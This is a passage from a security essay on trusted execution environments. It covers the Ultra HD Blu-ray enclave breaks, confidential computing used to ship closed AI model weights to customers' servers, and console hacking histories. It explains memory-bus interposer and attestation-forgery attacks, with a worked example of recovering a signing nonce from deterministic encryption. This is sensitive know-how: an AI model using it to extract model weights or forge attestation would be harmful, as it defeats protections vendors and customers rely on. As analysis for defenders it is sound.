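According to van Schaik and colleagues, any company that sends secrets to customers' enclaves must decide whether to serve outdated machines. Refusing them turns away honest customers who cannot get a BIOS update or do not know how to install one, but serving them lets an owner use a published attack to take the secrets. CyberLink chose to serve outdated machines, and the researchers expected it to keep doing so.

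A strict policy would have reduced the risk but not removed it. *CacheOut* cites follow-up work in 2020 that extracted real attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel still trusted. In 2022 van Schaik and colleagues did much the same on a server that Intel's service still rated as trusted because Intel had not yet acted on ÆPIC Leak. They used the server to join Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private transactions in SGX enclaves, and extracted the master key held by every machine on the network. That key could decrypt every private transaction since the chain's launch.

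Secret Network chose revocation. It stopped accepting new machines three days after the researchers reported the problem, and later readmitted types of hardware that did not have the flaw. This could not protect past transactions, or stop an owner who had already joined from extracting the key later. SGX.Fail notes that joining took no special skill and that the harder work of extracting the key could be done later. If an attested machine keeps a secret in storage, its owner can wait for the next flaw to extract it.

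Freezing registration was possible for a network with relatively few, technically skilled operators. CyberLink had a large audience of ordinary film viewers, many of whom had probably never updated a BIOS. The researchers recommended giving each small group of CyberLink's customers its own keys and using AACS 2.1, a revision with better ways of tracing a pirated copy to the keys that decrypted it. The licensing body could then exclude those keys from new discs and inconvenience only that group.

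They also suggested letting the operating system install SGX fixes and restore trust. Intel had recently introduced such a mechanism, but only for a newer attestation system that PowerDVD did not use.

### Copies from 2017

Pirates were copying Ultra HD Blu-rays before the researchers' work. TechRadar's *Ultra HD Blu-rays have already been pirated and shared on torrent sites* reported a 53-gigabyte copy of *The Smurfs 2* when the format was about a year old. In June 2018, TorrentFreak reported that a Russian company was selling a program that copied Ultra HD discs. AACS 2.1, which appeared on two films that May, had blocked the program until the company got around the protection about a month later.

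Nobody had publicly explained how to break the encryption, and it is unclear whether the keys came from PCs, standalone players or somewhere else. The enclave may have remained secure until 2022, or somebody may have broken it privately years earlier. The enclave did keep the public from learning how AACS 2 worked. According to the programme entry for *Full AACSess*, a 2023 CCC talk, nobody outside had published anything further about how it worked until then.

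These copies also weaken the case for a stricter policy at CyberLink. If it had refused outdated PCs, it would have lost customers and the films would still have reached pirate sites.

### The end of SGX on consumer processors

Intel listed SGX as deprecated in the datasheets for its 11th- and 12th-generation desktop processors, as gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) reported. An Intel support article confirms that PCs with these or newer processors cannot play Ultra HD discs.

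CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advised customers to keep using 7th- to 10th-generation Intel processors, and to check that new versions of Windows and Intel's drivers still supported SGX before installing them. Customers who wanted to keep watching their discs therefore had a reason to put off updates, even though the discs' protection depended on them.

What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* predicted little effect, since few PCs still had disc drives. But the people affected had bought compatible drives, processors and software, as well as the discs. In November 2023 CyberLink dropped Ultra HD playback from the versions of PowerDVD that had offered it. In a forum thread started by BijouMan (2023), another user thought older discs might still play, but was less sure about newer ones because the program had to go online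 to support them.

Intel then closed its attestation service. *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* lists 2 April 2025 as the planned closing date, and the reason given is that many of the products that used the service were at or near the end of their support. According to CyberLink's support pages, Ultra HD playback is no longer possible on Windows PCs as of April 2025. The closure probably explains that date, since PowerDVD needed Intel's confirmation to obtain new keys. Legitimate buyers had to switch to a standalone player, while pirated copies still played on any PC.

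SGX remains in Intel's server processors. According to Unmitigated Risk, a researcher named Ermolov extracted an SGX root key from the fuses of an Intel Gemini Lake chip in March 2026, and no update can repair this.

| Protection | Event | Date | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACS on HD DVD and Blu-ray | Program for decrypting HD DVDs | December 2006 | Under a year |
| SGX attestation keys, first public break | *SgxPectre Attacks* | February 2018 | About 2½ years |
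| Ultra HD discs, first copy | Film on a pirate site | 2017 | About a year |
| AACS 2.1, usable break | Updated copying program | June 2018 | About a month |
| PowerDVD's enclave, first public break | SGX.Fail | Late 2022 | Nearly 6 years |

The six-year figure for PowerDVD starts from its certification in December 2016. Foreshadow, the flaw the researchers used, became public 20 months later, so a skilled owner could have extracted the enclave's secrets for most of the six years.

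## Closed AI models on customers' own servers

Chipmakers have since extended the idea behind SGX from single programs to whole virtual machines. A confidential virtual machine runs a complete operating system and its programs inside a TEE. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Cloud customers use them to hide data from the company whose computers they rent. In 2026 AI vendors began to offer the opposite arrangement, in which the vendor hides its model from the customer who owns the computer.

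### What vendors offer

In May 2026, at Dell's annual conference, NVIDIA announced that Google's closed Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell PowerEdge XE9780 servers. It is offered through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud services on computers outside its own data centres. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash and lists secure start-up firmware and attestation among the protections. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, also planned to bring its latest models to customers' Dell servers. Both offerings rely on NVIDIA Confidential Computing, which extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model.

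At the same event, Dell promoted other models that need no such protection because their weights are public, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.6. OpenAI agreed to connect its coding agent, Codex, to data that customers keep on Dell systems, but did not announce that it would put its model weights there.

NVIDIA says that confidential computing protects both the developer's model and the customer's data. By its account, a cloud subscription protects the model but requires customers to send their data off-site, while open weights let customers keep their data on their own servers but expose the model. NVIDIA also says that customers who use a model heavily can predict their costs better this way than if they paid for each request. In Schneier and Shostack's smart card terms, the customer is the cardholder, and the developer owns the data on the card.

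### From encrypted file to running model

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, a blueprint for vendors who want to deliver closed models this way. It works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them to the customer. It also writes a release policy that lists the approved software by its measurements.
2. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine from an approved disk image, and the processor measures the image.
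3. The virtual machine asks each GPU for a signed report on its identity and firmware, and agrees on a secret session key with it.
4. A key-release service receives evidence about both the processor and the GPUs, and compares it with the developer's policy.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the key. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own memory.
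6. The customer's staff send requests to the model. The developer sees neither the requests nor the answers.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes NVIDIA's design of the report for an earlier GPU generation. The factory burns a private identity key into each GPU's fuses and destroys all other copies. At every full reset, the GPU generates a new attestation key, which the identity key certifies. The party checking the GPU sends a random number that the GPU must include in its signed report, so nobody can reuse an old report. NVIDIA's attestation service then checks the signature, whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate, and whether the firmware measurements match the expected values. Customers without an internet connection can check reports locally, but their list of revoked certificates may be out of date.

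The protection slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Current Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt the links between up to eight GPUs. Large models need several GPUs because their weights do not fit on one.

### What the protection leaves out

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, this design should keep anyone who controls the host computer, hypervisor, storage or network from seeing the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory "through normal platform control". The document lists threats the design does not protect against, including vulnerable code inside the virtual machine, a compromised administrator of the key-release service, and "side channels, or physical attack". A side channel is a leak through something like timing or memory traffic.

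The same document says that the platform operator, who runs the server, should not be trusted with unencrypted weights. On the customer's premises, that operator is normally the customer. The design is therefore meant to stop the customer's administrators from stealing the weights through software, but it does not cover attacks on the hardware.

NVIDIA set a more ambitious goal in 2023. Nertney wanted to ensure that interposers "cannot leak data or code" from ordinary server memory or the PCIe bus, which connects the processor to the GPU, and excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. NVIDIA's own encryption covers the PCIe bus, but the design relied on Intel's and AMD's encryption for server memory. Researchers defeated that encryption with cheap interposers in 2025.

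Cohere's *Security Model* describes similar limits for Model Vault Encrypted, a service that Cohere operates itself. The service is meant to keep customers' requests and the answers secret from Cohere and its cloud provider. Cohere lists side channels and attacks needing "deep physical access" as residual risks, giving power analysis and invasive chip probing as examples. Physical attacks can be easier than these examples suggest, since an attacker can fit an interposer to a memory slot in minutes.

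Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design guide that lists delivery to a customer's own premises among the uses of the technology. It counts physical access and theft of attestation signing keys among the risks that come with the underlying hardware, which a developer cannot remove by writing better software. It also covers several mistakes that developers can avoid:

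- **Old versions.** If a developer withdraws a flawed version of its protected software but the key-release service still accepts it, an attacker can run that version and obtain the key. Xbox hackers did much the same with old menu programs that still had valid signatures.
- **Location of the key service.** A service under anyone else's control, protected only by software rules, can be made to decrypt the weights.
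- **Stored copies.** An attacker can keep the encrypted weights until the key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption. A customer with its own server receives the encrypted files as part of the product.

For models whose theft would be especially dangerous, the guide refers to a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five security levels for weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to defend against leading hacking groups and states. RAND strongly recommends TEEs at these levels, but requires that they protect against physical attacks. Neither Intel nor AMD offers that protection for confidential virtual machines.

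### Why repeated ciphertext leaks

When a server of this kind writes data *x* to memory address *a*, the processor sends the memory chip the encrypted value

*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *x*)

The key *K* never leaves the processor, so a single *c* captured by an interposer reveals nothing about *x*. But *K* stays the same while the system runs, and nothing else in the formula changes from one write to the next. The encryption is therefore deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same *c*.

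The interposer can therefore detect when a value repeats. An attacker who knows which values are possible can then work out which one the processor wrote. Attestation signatures are vulnerable to this because, like Sony's signatures on PlayStation 3 software, they depend on a secret random number *k*. The signer multiplies a fixed point *P* by *k*. To save time, a program may prepare a table of small multiples of *P* and work through *k* a few bits at a time, copying the entry it needs to a working location.

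With two binary digits at a time the table has four entries. Everybody can calculate them, and only the order in which the program uses them is secret. Suppose the attacker has found out how each entry looks once encrypted at the working location:

| Entry copied | Encrypted value on the wires |
|---|---|
| 0 | KQ |
| *P* | WD |
| 2*P* | BX |
| 3*P* | TM |

If the interposer now records WD followed by TM, the program used *P* and then 3*P*. The digits of *k* in base 4 are 1 and 3, so *k* = 1 × 4 + 3 = 7. The attacker can then compute the private key from *k*, as the PlayStation 3 hackers did. They needed two signatures with the same *k*, but an attacker with an interposer needs only one, even if the signer chooses *k* perfectly.

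Mixing in a counter that changes with every write would prevent this, because the same data would look different each time. SGX did this on consumer PCs, but the processor had to keep track of the counters, which limited encrypted memory to 512 megabytes. Server versions dropped the counters to support up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that Intel discontinued the PC version partly for performance reasons, and calls waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

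Without counters, the processor also cannot detect stale data. If an attacker puts an old *c* back at its original address, it still decrypts correctly. The Xbox 360's designers faced the same limit on space and hashed only the hypervisor.

NVIDIA avoided the problem on the PCIe bus. Nertney calls it "unacceptable" for identical messages to look identical once encrypted, so the GPU's links mix in a value that changes with each message. The weights are therefore more strongly encrypted on their way to the GPU than in the server's main memory.

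### Interposers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, an attack that works on DDR4, an older type of server memory. After the KU Leuven team's 2024 BadRAM attack, Intel and AMD had added start-up checks for different memory addresses that lead to the same location. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during start-up and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to KU Leuven, the interposer costs less than €50 and needs only limited access to the motherboard. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack let attackers corrupt or replay encrypted memory on both SGX and SEV-SNP.

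WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also worked on DDR4 memory but only recorded the traffic without altering it. The researchers slowed the traffic enough for old equipment to record it and extracted an SGX attestation key, within 45 minutes according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the second-hand electronics cost under $1,000.

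In October 2025 the same group, which included some of the people who had broken PowerDVD's protection, extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report tapping the memory for less than $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated analyzers, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The designers of the first Xbox had similarly misjudged Huang's bus tap.

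The attacker in TEE.fail also has to control the operating system, to direct the target data to the memory module that the interposer monitors. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature, on machines that Intel rated fully up to date. They also extracted a signing key from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips, which hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from someone tapping the memory wires. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

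*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) followed in September 2026. Each interposer cost $159 in parts, not counting research and assembly. Unlike the one in TEE.fail, it runs at the memory's full speed, which makes it harder to notice. It can also make the memory module discard a write without the processor finding out, so the old data stays in place and decrypts correctly. Hotz's button similarly stopped deletions from reaching the PlayStation 3's memory in 2010.

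De Meulemeester and colleagues used dropped writes to take over the tables that decide which memory each TDX virtual machine may use. This gave them two attacks that matter to an owner trying to get at weights:

- They switched somebody else's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original data, and the virtual machine's attestation showed no change.
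- They ran a virtual machine of their own and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a genuine report containing the false measurement.

The debug attack works only in TDX's default mode. The optional stronger mode blocks it but does not prevent the forged measurement. A month earlier, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had listed detection of replayed, corrupted or remapped memory among TDX's properties.

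| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Protected memory redirected on SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | A memory slot and control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys, and a signing key from an AMD virtual machine |
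| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | One short visit and control of the server's software | TDX memory read, attestation forged |

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

### How a stolen processor key exposes the model

None of these attacks involves the GPU, whose identity key stays in its fuses. An owner who wants the weights doesn't need that key, because NVIDIA's architecture sends the decryption key for the weights to the virtual machine on the main processor.

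An owner with a stolen attestation key can sign a statement that the approved virtual machine is running, as the researchers did to CyberLink's server. The key-release service also requires a report from a genuine GPU, but Chuang and colleagues found they could present another computer's GPU report as their own. The service would receive two reports with valid signatures, neither describing the machine that requested the key. If it released the key, the owner could decrypt the weights with an ordinary program without ever starting the GPU's protected mode.

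Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the deception on two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. The demonstration did not involve closed weights, and a developer may add its own checks before releasing a key.

One check is to accept only particular chips. Chuang and colleagues recommend this for servers known to be in physically secure places, and some blockchain networks have begun to do it. A developer that delivers models to a customer could likewise list that customer's processors. This would stop a stranger with a stolen key, but the customer could still put an interposer in a listed server. Verifying the server's location doesn't help either, because the correct location is the customer's building.

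Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that would depend less on the main processor. The GPU would receive the decryption key directly after proving its identity, and the rest of the server would only pass along encrypted data. An attacker who stole the main processor's attestation key would still have to break the GPU or the key-release service to obtain the weights.

Attestation can also fail without a stolen key, because it identifies software and not the particular machine at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from showing the client a legitimate server and diverting its data to a compromised one. The affected systems include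 Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. In an on-premises deployment, the key-release service acts as the client, so a service using such a protocol could send the model's decryption key to the wrong machine.

### Attacks that need no hardware

A customer who owns a server also controls its firmware and hypervisor, and some attacks need nothing more. AMD's processors contain a small security processor, similar to those that start the Xbox One and PlayStation 5. It prepares the table recording which memory belongs to which virtual machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can reroute the security processor's memory traffic to a device under the host's control. The setup then appears to succeed, but the real table stays unprotected. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. The group behind Mior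 had attacked the same routing before. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (November 2026) also covers Skyfall, another attack that exposes data in these virtual machines.

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a software attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. The researchers took over the security processor, then used flaws in the circuit that guards the fuses to read out a secret seed. The chip calculates a different attestation key for each firmware version from this seed, so anyone who has the seed can sign as a chip with the newest firmware.

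An interposer adds to *v* in the earlier cost formula, because each owner has to buy one and open a server. A software attack brings *v* close to zero. But the number of owners matters less here than it did for consoles, since one successful owner could copy the weights for everybody.

### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for such attacks, and named the 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the DDR5 platforms concerned. AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because "physical vector attacks are out of scope" for SEV-SNP. It gave the KU Leuven team the same answer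 in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update, so the makers could have done little for servers already sold.

The reply is reasonable for the market these processors were designed for. Cloud companies keep their servers in guarded buildings, and a customer who rents one mostly fears a software intruder or a dishonest administrator. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads, explicitly assumes that whoever houses the machine will not probe its memory or swap its modules, even though it does not trust the hypervisor that the same company runs. A tenant may find it plausible that a large cloud provider would not attack its own servers, since it has a reputation to lose and thousands of other customers.

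De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that physical attacks should not be excluded even for clouds, because technicians, contractors and suppliers can reach the machines and a government can compel access. KU Leuven says an attack with its interposer leaves no trace.

The assumption fails more plainly on a customer's own premises. The customer houses the machine and is also the party the weights have to be hidden from, so excluding its physical attacks excludes the main adversary. A developer can still rely on contracts, audits and most customers wanting to use the model rather than steal it. But these are reasons to trust the customer, and the hardware was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. They also protect less against a dishonest employee with access to the server room than against the company itself.

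The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, says a TEE should make access by the machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack", an economic test that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote. Microsoft applied a similar test to the Xbox, where it wanted an attack to cost more than ten games. A $159 interposer, or even $1,000 of second-hand equipment, costs very little compared with the value of a leading closed model. An attacker also needs skill and an expensive server, but the customer has already paid for the server.

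Some vendors make devices that detect or resist being opened, and a developer could add such protection around the whole machine. Neither Intel's nor AMD's processors provide this protection.

### What nobody has shown

Nobody appears to have publicly extracted weights from the memory of a GPU running in confidential mode. The interposer attacks do not carry over directly, because GPU memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer. An owner would have to open the package and tap the connections inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the data there is unencrypted, so someone who managed this could read the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes rearranging weights in GPU memory, calls them an unusually stable target because they stay there as long as the model runs and the GPU reads them in a predictable order.

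Researchers have taken weights from less protected systems. In *GPUBreach* (2026), the attacker shared an ordinary GPU with the victim and used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. This let the attacker access the victim's memory and copy weights from it. Comparing simple statistics, such as the average value in each layer, identified the model's family with a similarity above 0.99. The experiment did not include running the stolen model. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing encrypted memory.

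The lack of a public break is weak evidence of how hard one would be. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an outside security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential mode, found that NVIDIA had left many details undocumented and kept most of the software closed. Google's preview had been available for only seven months by December 2026. An owner who forges attestation also doesn't need to read the GPU's memory.

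## How long each protection held, and why

The protections described so far lasted from a few months to more than ten years. The table below lists their dates and adds Nintendo's Switch and Switch 2. The intervals in brackets run from the date of sale, or from publication for HDCP. A cell is empty where no reliable date is public.

| Product | On sale | First public break | Usable break | First copy | Could the vendor patch it? | Class break? |
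|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | May 2002 (6 months) | July 2003 (20 months), sooner with a modchip | | No | Yes |
| Xbox 360, copied discs | Nov 2005 | May 2006 (6 months) | May 2006 (6 months) | May 2006 (6 months) | Partly | Yes |
| Xbox 360, home-made software | Nov 2005 | Dec 2006 (13 months) | Nov 2009 (4 years) | | Yes, until the reset glitch of 2011 | Yes |
| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Jan 2010 (3 years 2 months) | Aug 2010 (3 years 9 months) | Aug 2010 (3 years 9 months) | USB bug yes, signing keys no | Yes |
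| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | Dec 2015 (2 years 1 month) | Early 2018 (about 4 years) | Early 2018 (about 4 years) | Yes | Yes, on old firmware |
| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | July 2024 (10 years 8 months) | None by March 2026 | July 2024 (10 years 8 months) | 2024 flaws yes, boot ROM no | Yes |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | Mar 2017 (11 days) | Apr 2018 (13 months) | | Boot ROM no | Yes, on early consoles |
| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | Nov 2021 (12 months) | Oct 2022 (1 year 11 months) | | Yes, except the boot ROM keys | Yes, on old firmware |
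| Switch 2 | June 2025 | June 2025 (1 day) | None by July 2026 | | Yes | Yes |
| HDCP 1 | 2000 | Sept 2010 (about 10 years) | | | No | Yes |
| HDCP 2.2 | 2012 | Nov 2015 (3 years 3 months) | Nov 2015 (3 years 3 months) | | Only by revoking converter boxes | Yes |
| AACS | 2006 | Dec 2006 (under a year) | | | For new discs only | Yes |
| Ultra HD Blu-ray | 2016 | Late 2022 (about 6 years) | By June 2018 (about 2 years) | 2017 (about a year) | For new discs only | Yes |
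| Widevine L3 in browsers | 2019 version | Oct 2020 (under 21 months) | Oct 2020 (under 21 months) | | Yes | Yes |
| Widevine L1, Pixel 4 XL | Oct 2019 | May 2021 (19 months) | | | Yes | The flaw yes, the extracted key no |

Fragster's *Nintendo Switch 2 Vulnerability Uncovered One Day After Launch* reports that the Switch's first break gave hackers only the limited privileges of an ordinary program. In April 2018, Kate Temkin of the group ReSwitched revealed a more serious exploit, Fusée Gelée, according to Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018). The Switch's Nvidia processor has a recovery mode in its boot ROM that accepts requests over USB. An overlong request overwrites the boot ROM's working memory, which lets the owner's code take over before the chip has checked any signature.

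The Switch 2 has had only limited exploits so far. David Buchanan, who broke Widevine's L3 in 2019, showed one a day after launch and said it had no practical purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch*. In July 2026, Noorali (*Switch 2*, 2026) described another that did not let owners install custom firmware or play pirated games.

Five of the eight consoles had a public break within a year of going on sale, but fewer had a usable one in that time. The Xbox 360 had one for copied discs, and the first Xbox perhaps had one for owners who bought a modchip.

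A longer list of protections does not guarantee that a console will hold out longer. Slides by bushing and colleagues compare four consoles that all had a boot ROM inside a chip and used public-key cryptography. Yet by the slides' figures, they lasted between one month, for the Wii, and four years, for the PlayStation 3.

### Shared secrets

The first Xbox, which used one key for every console, fits the idea that shared secrets make a product fall quickly. HDCP 1 is an exception, because nobody published its master key until 2010, although Crosby had explained how to break it in 2001. The Xbox 360 gave every console its own key, but people were playing copied discs on it after six months.

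The harm a break does to the vendor depends on the shared secrets it exposes. Microsoft, Sony and Intel could not replace the exposed keys in products already sold, but Google could replace the one in Widevine L3.

### Parts outside the protected chip

The first Xbox sent its key over a bus between chips, the Xbox 360 relied on a disc drive made by another company, and the first AACS players kept their keys in a PC's ordinary memory. All three protections failed within a year. The Xbox One's designers trusted only the processor die, and its protection lasted longer than any other console's.

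The PlayStation 4 also had an exposed part. marcan (2016), in *Console Hacking 2016*, explained how fail0verflow got its first copy of the console's kernel, starting after a hacker congress in December 2014:

1. The main processor is connected to a support chip by PCIe, a link that lets a device read and write the processor's memory directly. The group cut the link and put a reconfigurable chip on the processor's side, posing as the support chip.
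2. PCIe tolerates long delays, so the group could first run it over a slow serial cable, at about one fifty-thousandth of the speed of a single PCIe lane.
3. The processor has a circuit that limits which memory a device may reach, but it works in blocks of 64 kilobytes. To read a little data from flash storage, Sony's kernel opened a whole block, which also contained part of the kernel's own working memory.
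4. The false support chip overwrote that memory, took control of the kernel and copied it out.

Once the group had the code, it could look for bugs that an owner could exploit without any wiring. marcan also warned designers about the faster memory bus, which the group had not attacked: "don't assume we can't own DDR5, because we will".

Exposed parts do not explain how long protection lasted on the consoles in the middle of the table. The PlayStation 3's memory bus could be probed from launch, but nobody publicly attacked it for more than three years. The flaw that broke the Switch's protection was inside the processor. The group fail0verflow said it obtained the PlayStation 5's keys entirely through software.

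### Code that nobody can change

Public breaks of the root of trust came after six months on the first Xbox, 13 months on the Switch, about four years on the PlayStation 3 and more than 12 years on the Xbox One. Nobody can update a boot ROM, but given this range, that is a poor guide to how soon somebody will break it. The amount of input it accepts from the owner probably matters more. The Switch's boot ROM accepted USB requests, and its flaw was "so obvious that multiple people have independently discovered it", according to fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*. Microsoft had turned off the Xbox One's debugging interfaces.

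Unchangeable code does determine how long a break lasts. Every Switch with the original processor remains vulnerable, as sergioprado.blog points out.

The Xbox One's boot ROM is also evidence against Steil's 2005 advice to designers. He told them to make attacks impossible or not to bother, because obstacles would not slow hackers significantly. The ROM's random pauses and hidden status codes were obstacles that did not make glitching impossible, but Gaasedelen still needed about two years, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) calls the result impractical for widespread use.

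### Updates and revocation

The vendor's ability to update explains much of the gap between the first public break and a usable one. SpecterDev published a kernel exploit for PlayStation 4 firmware 4.05 on 27 December 2017, as TorrentFreak's *PS4 4.05 Kernel Exploit Released, Full Jailbreak Round the Corner* (2017) reported. Pirated games were online early the next year, according to Birch's *PlayStation 4 Pirated Games Now Available Online* (2018). But the firmware was already more than a year old, and International Business Times' *PS4 Hack Firmware 4.05 Unlocks Free Game Piracy, PS2 Emulation* noted that the vast majority of people could not use the method.

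Even after an update, hackers still know what they learned from an earlier version. When George Hotz broke the PlayStation 3's hypervisor, he told The Register (2010) that Sony had been right to "put all the security on at once". Apple had added the iPhone's protections gradually, which let him study the design while it was still weak. The PlayStation 4 supports his point. fail0verflow's *The First PS4 Kernel Exploit* says that the group got its copy of the kernel from firmware 1.01, and that Sony added many protections in later versions.

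### Linux and the motive to attack

Steil first argued that "Linux is inevitable" in 2007, during Felix Domke's talk on hacking the Xbox 360. His table listed twelve devices, and every locked one with a known date had been hacked within a year, except the PlayStation 3, which was still unbroken. He explained the pattern in *Playstation 3 Hacking*. Hobbyists who want to run Linux or their own programs are the first to break the lock, and piracy follows because the same lock stops both. A maker that allows Linux takes away its most capable attackers' motive.

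The PlayStation 3 seemed to confirm this after Sony released the slim model without Linux in September 2009. Hotz announced his break four months later, and the USB jailbreak followed seven months after that. fail0verflow said it was motivated by the removal of Linux, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. Steil went as far as to say that the PlayStation 3 would have been the first system nobody hacked if Sony had kept Linux.

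His readers disagreed about the motive. Several said that piracy drove most console hacking, and one admitted writing such a hack for piracy and adding restrictions only as cover. Domke replied that hobbyists usually come first because nobody can know whether paying for research will produce a break, and companies get involved once it has. He accepted that the Xbox 360's drive hack was an exception. Steil's own table contains another exception, listing piracy as the purpose of hacking the PlayStation 2, for which Sony officially supported Linux.

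A commenter on Hacker News offers a different explanation for the same dates, agreeing that Linux delayed the PlayStation 3's fall, but mainly because it misdirected people. Hackers spent years attacking the hypervisor from Linux, which is how Hotz got in, while a USB bug in Sony's own system offered a much easier route.

Later consoles give mixed results:

- **Xbox One.** Microsoft let owners run their own software in developer mode, and the console held for more than ten years. That fits Steil's argument, but Microsoft opened the mode to ordinary consoles only in 2016, so the console had already lasted over two years without it.
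- **PlayStation 4.** Sony never allowed Linux. A hacker called CTurt claimed a jailbreak on 14 December 2015, according to The Hacker News, and fail0verflow showed Linux later that month. fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015* (2015) mentions more than 7,000 lines of changes to make it run. Pirates followed two years later, in the order Steil described. But the first break took 25 months, about twice as long as for any locked device in his table.
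- **Switch.** Nintendo's locked console fell in 13 months, and fail0verflow used the break to run Linux. ReSwitched was also racing a group that planned to sell its own version of the exploit, and fail0verflow worried about a piracy modchip team. With a flaw this easy to find, the console would probably have fallen just as fast if Nintendo had allowed Linux.

The Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 went on sale in the same month with processors from the same company, but openness was not the only difference between them. marcan said that the PlayStation 4 had no hypervisor and that hackers could ignore its security processor. The Switch 2 is also hard to reconcile with Steil's argument, because Nintendo does not allow Linux on it, yet nobody had announced a jailbreak 13 months after its launch.

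A broader version of the argument holds up better. Even a poor design can last for years if people have little motive to break it. In the cases that lasted longest, people usually had an easier way to get what they wanted. Most Xbox One games were available on PC, pirates could copy a film from its disc more easily than from an HDCP cable, and PlayStation 3 owners could run Linux. The GameCube's weak security lasted a year, which Steil attributes to hackers being busy with the Xbox. Another Hacker News commenter thinks that cheap TV boxes delayed the hacking of Nintendo's Wii U.

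### A hypervisor that held for 18 years

The Xbox 360's hypervisor is a better test of engineering, because both Linux users and pirates wanted to break the console. After Microsoft patched the hypervisor's one known bug in January 2007, nobody published another software break until February 2025.

The hypervisor did not keep the console secure, because owners got around it through the disc drive and the reset glitch. A Hacker News commenter describes something similar on the Switch, where browser bugs are common but useless to attackers because the kernel is tiny and contains no drivers. The commenter also reports, second-hand, that this kernel has no security bugs. Hackers did not need a kernel bug, because the boot ROM flaw worked before the kernel was running.

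So good engineering can keep one component secure for many years against determined attackers, but owners will attack the parts around it. Of the five explanations, weak motive to attack and a small protected boundary best fit the protections that lasted longest. The Xbox One had both, so the table cannot show how long its protection would have lasted with only one of them.

### Limits of the evidence

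Eight consoles and a few film protections are too few to tell five explanations apart, especially as the cases are not independent. fail0verflow or its members helped break the PlayStation 3, 4 and 5, the Switch and HDCP 1. The table therefore partly reflects which systems interested a small group of people, and when.

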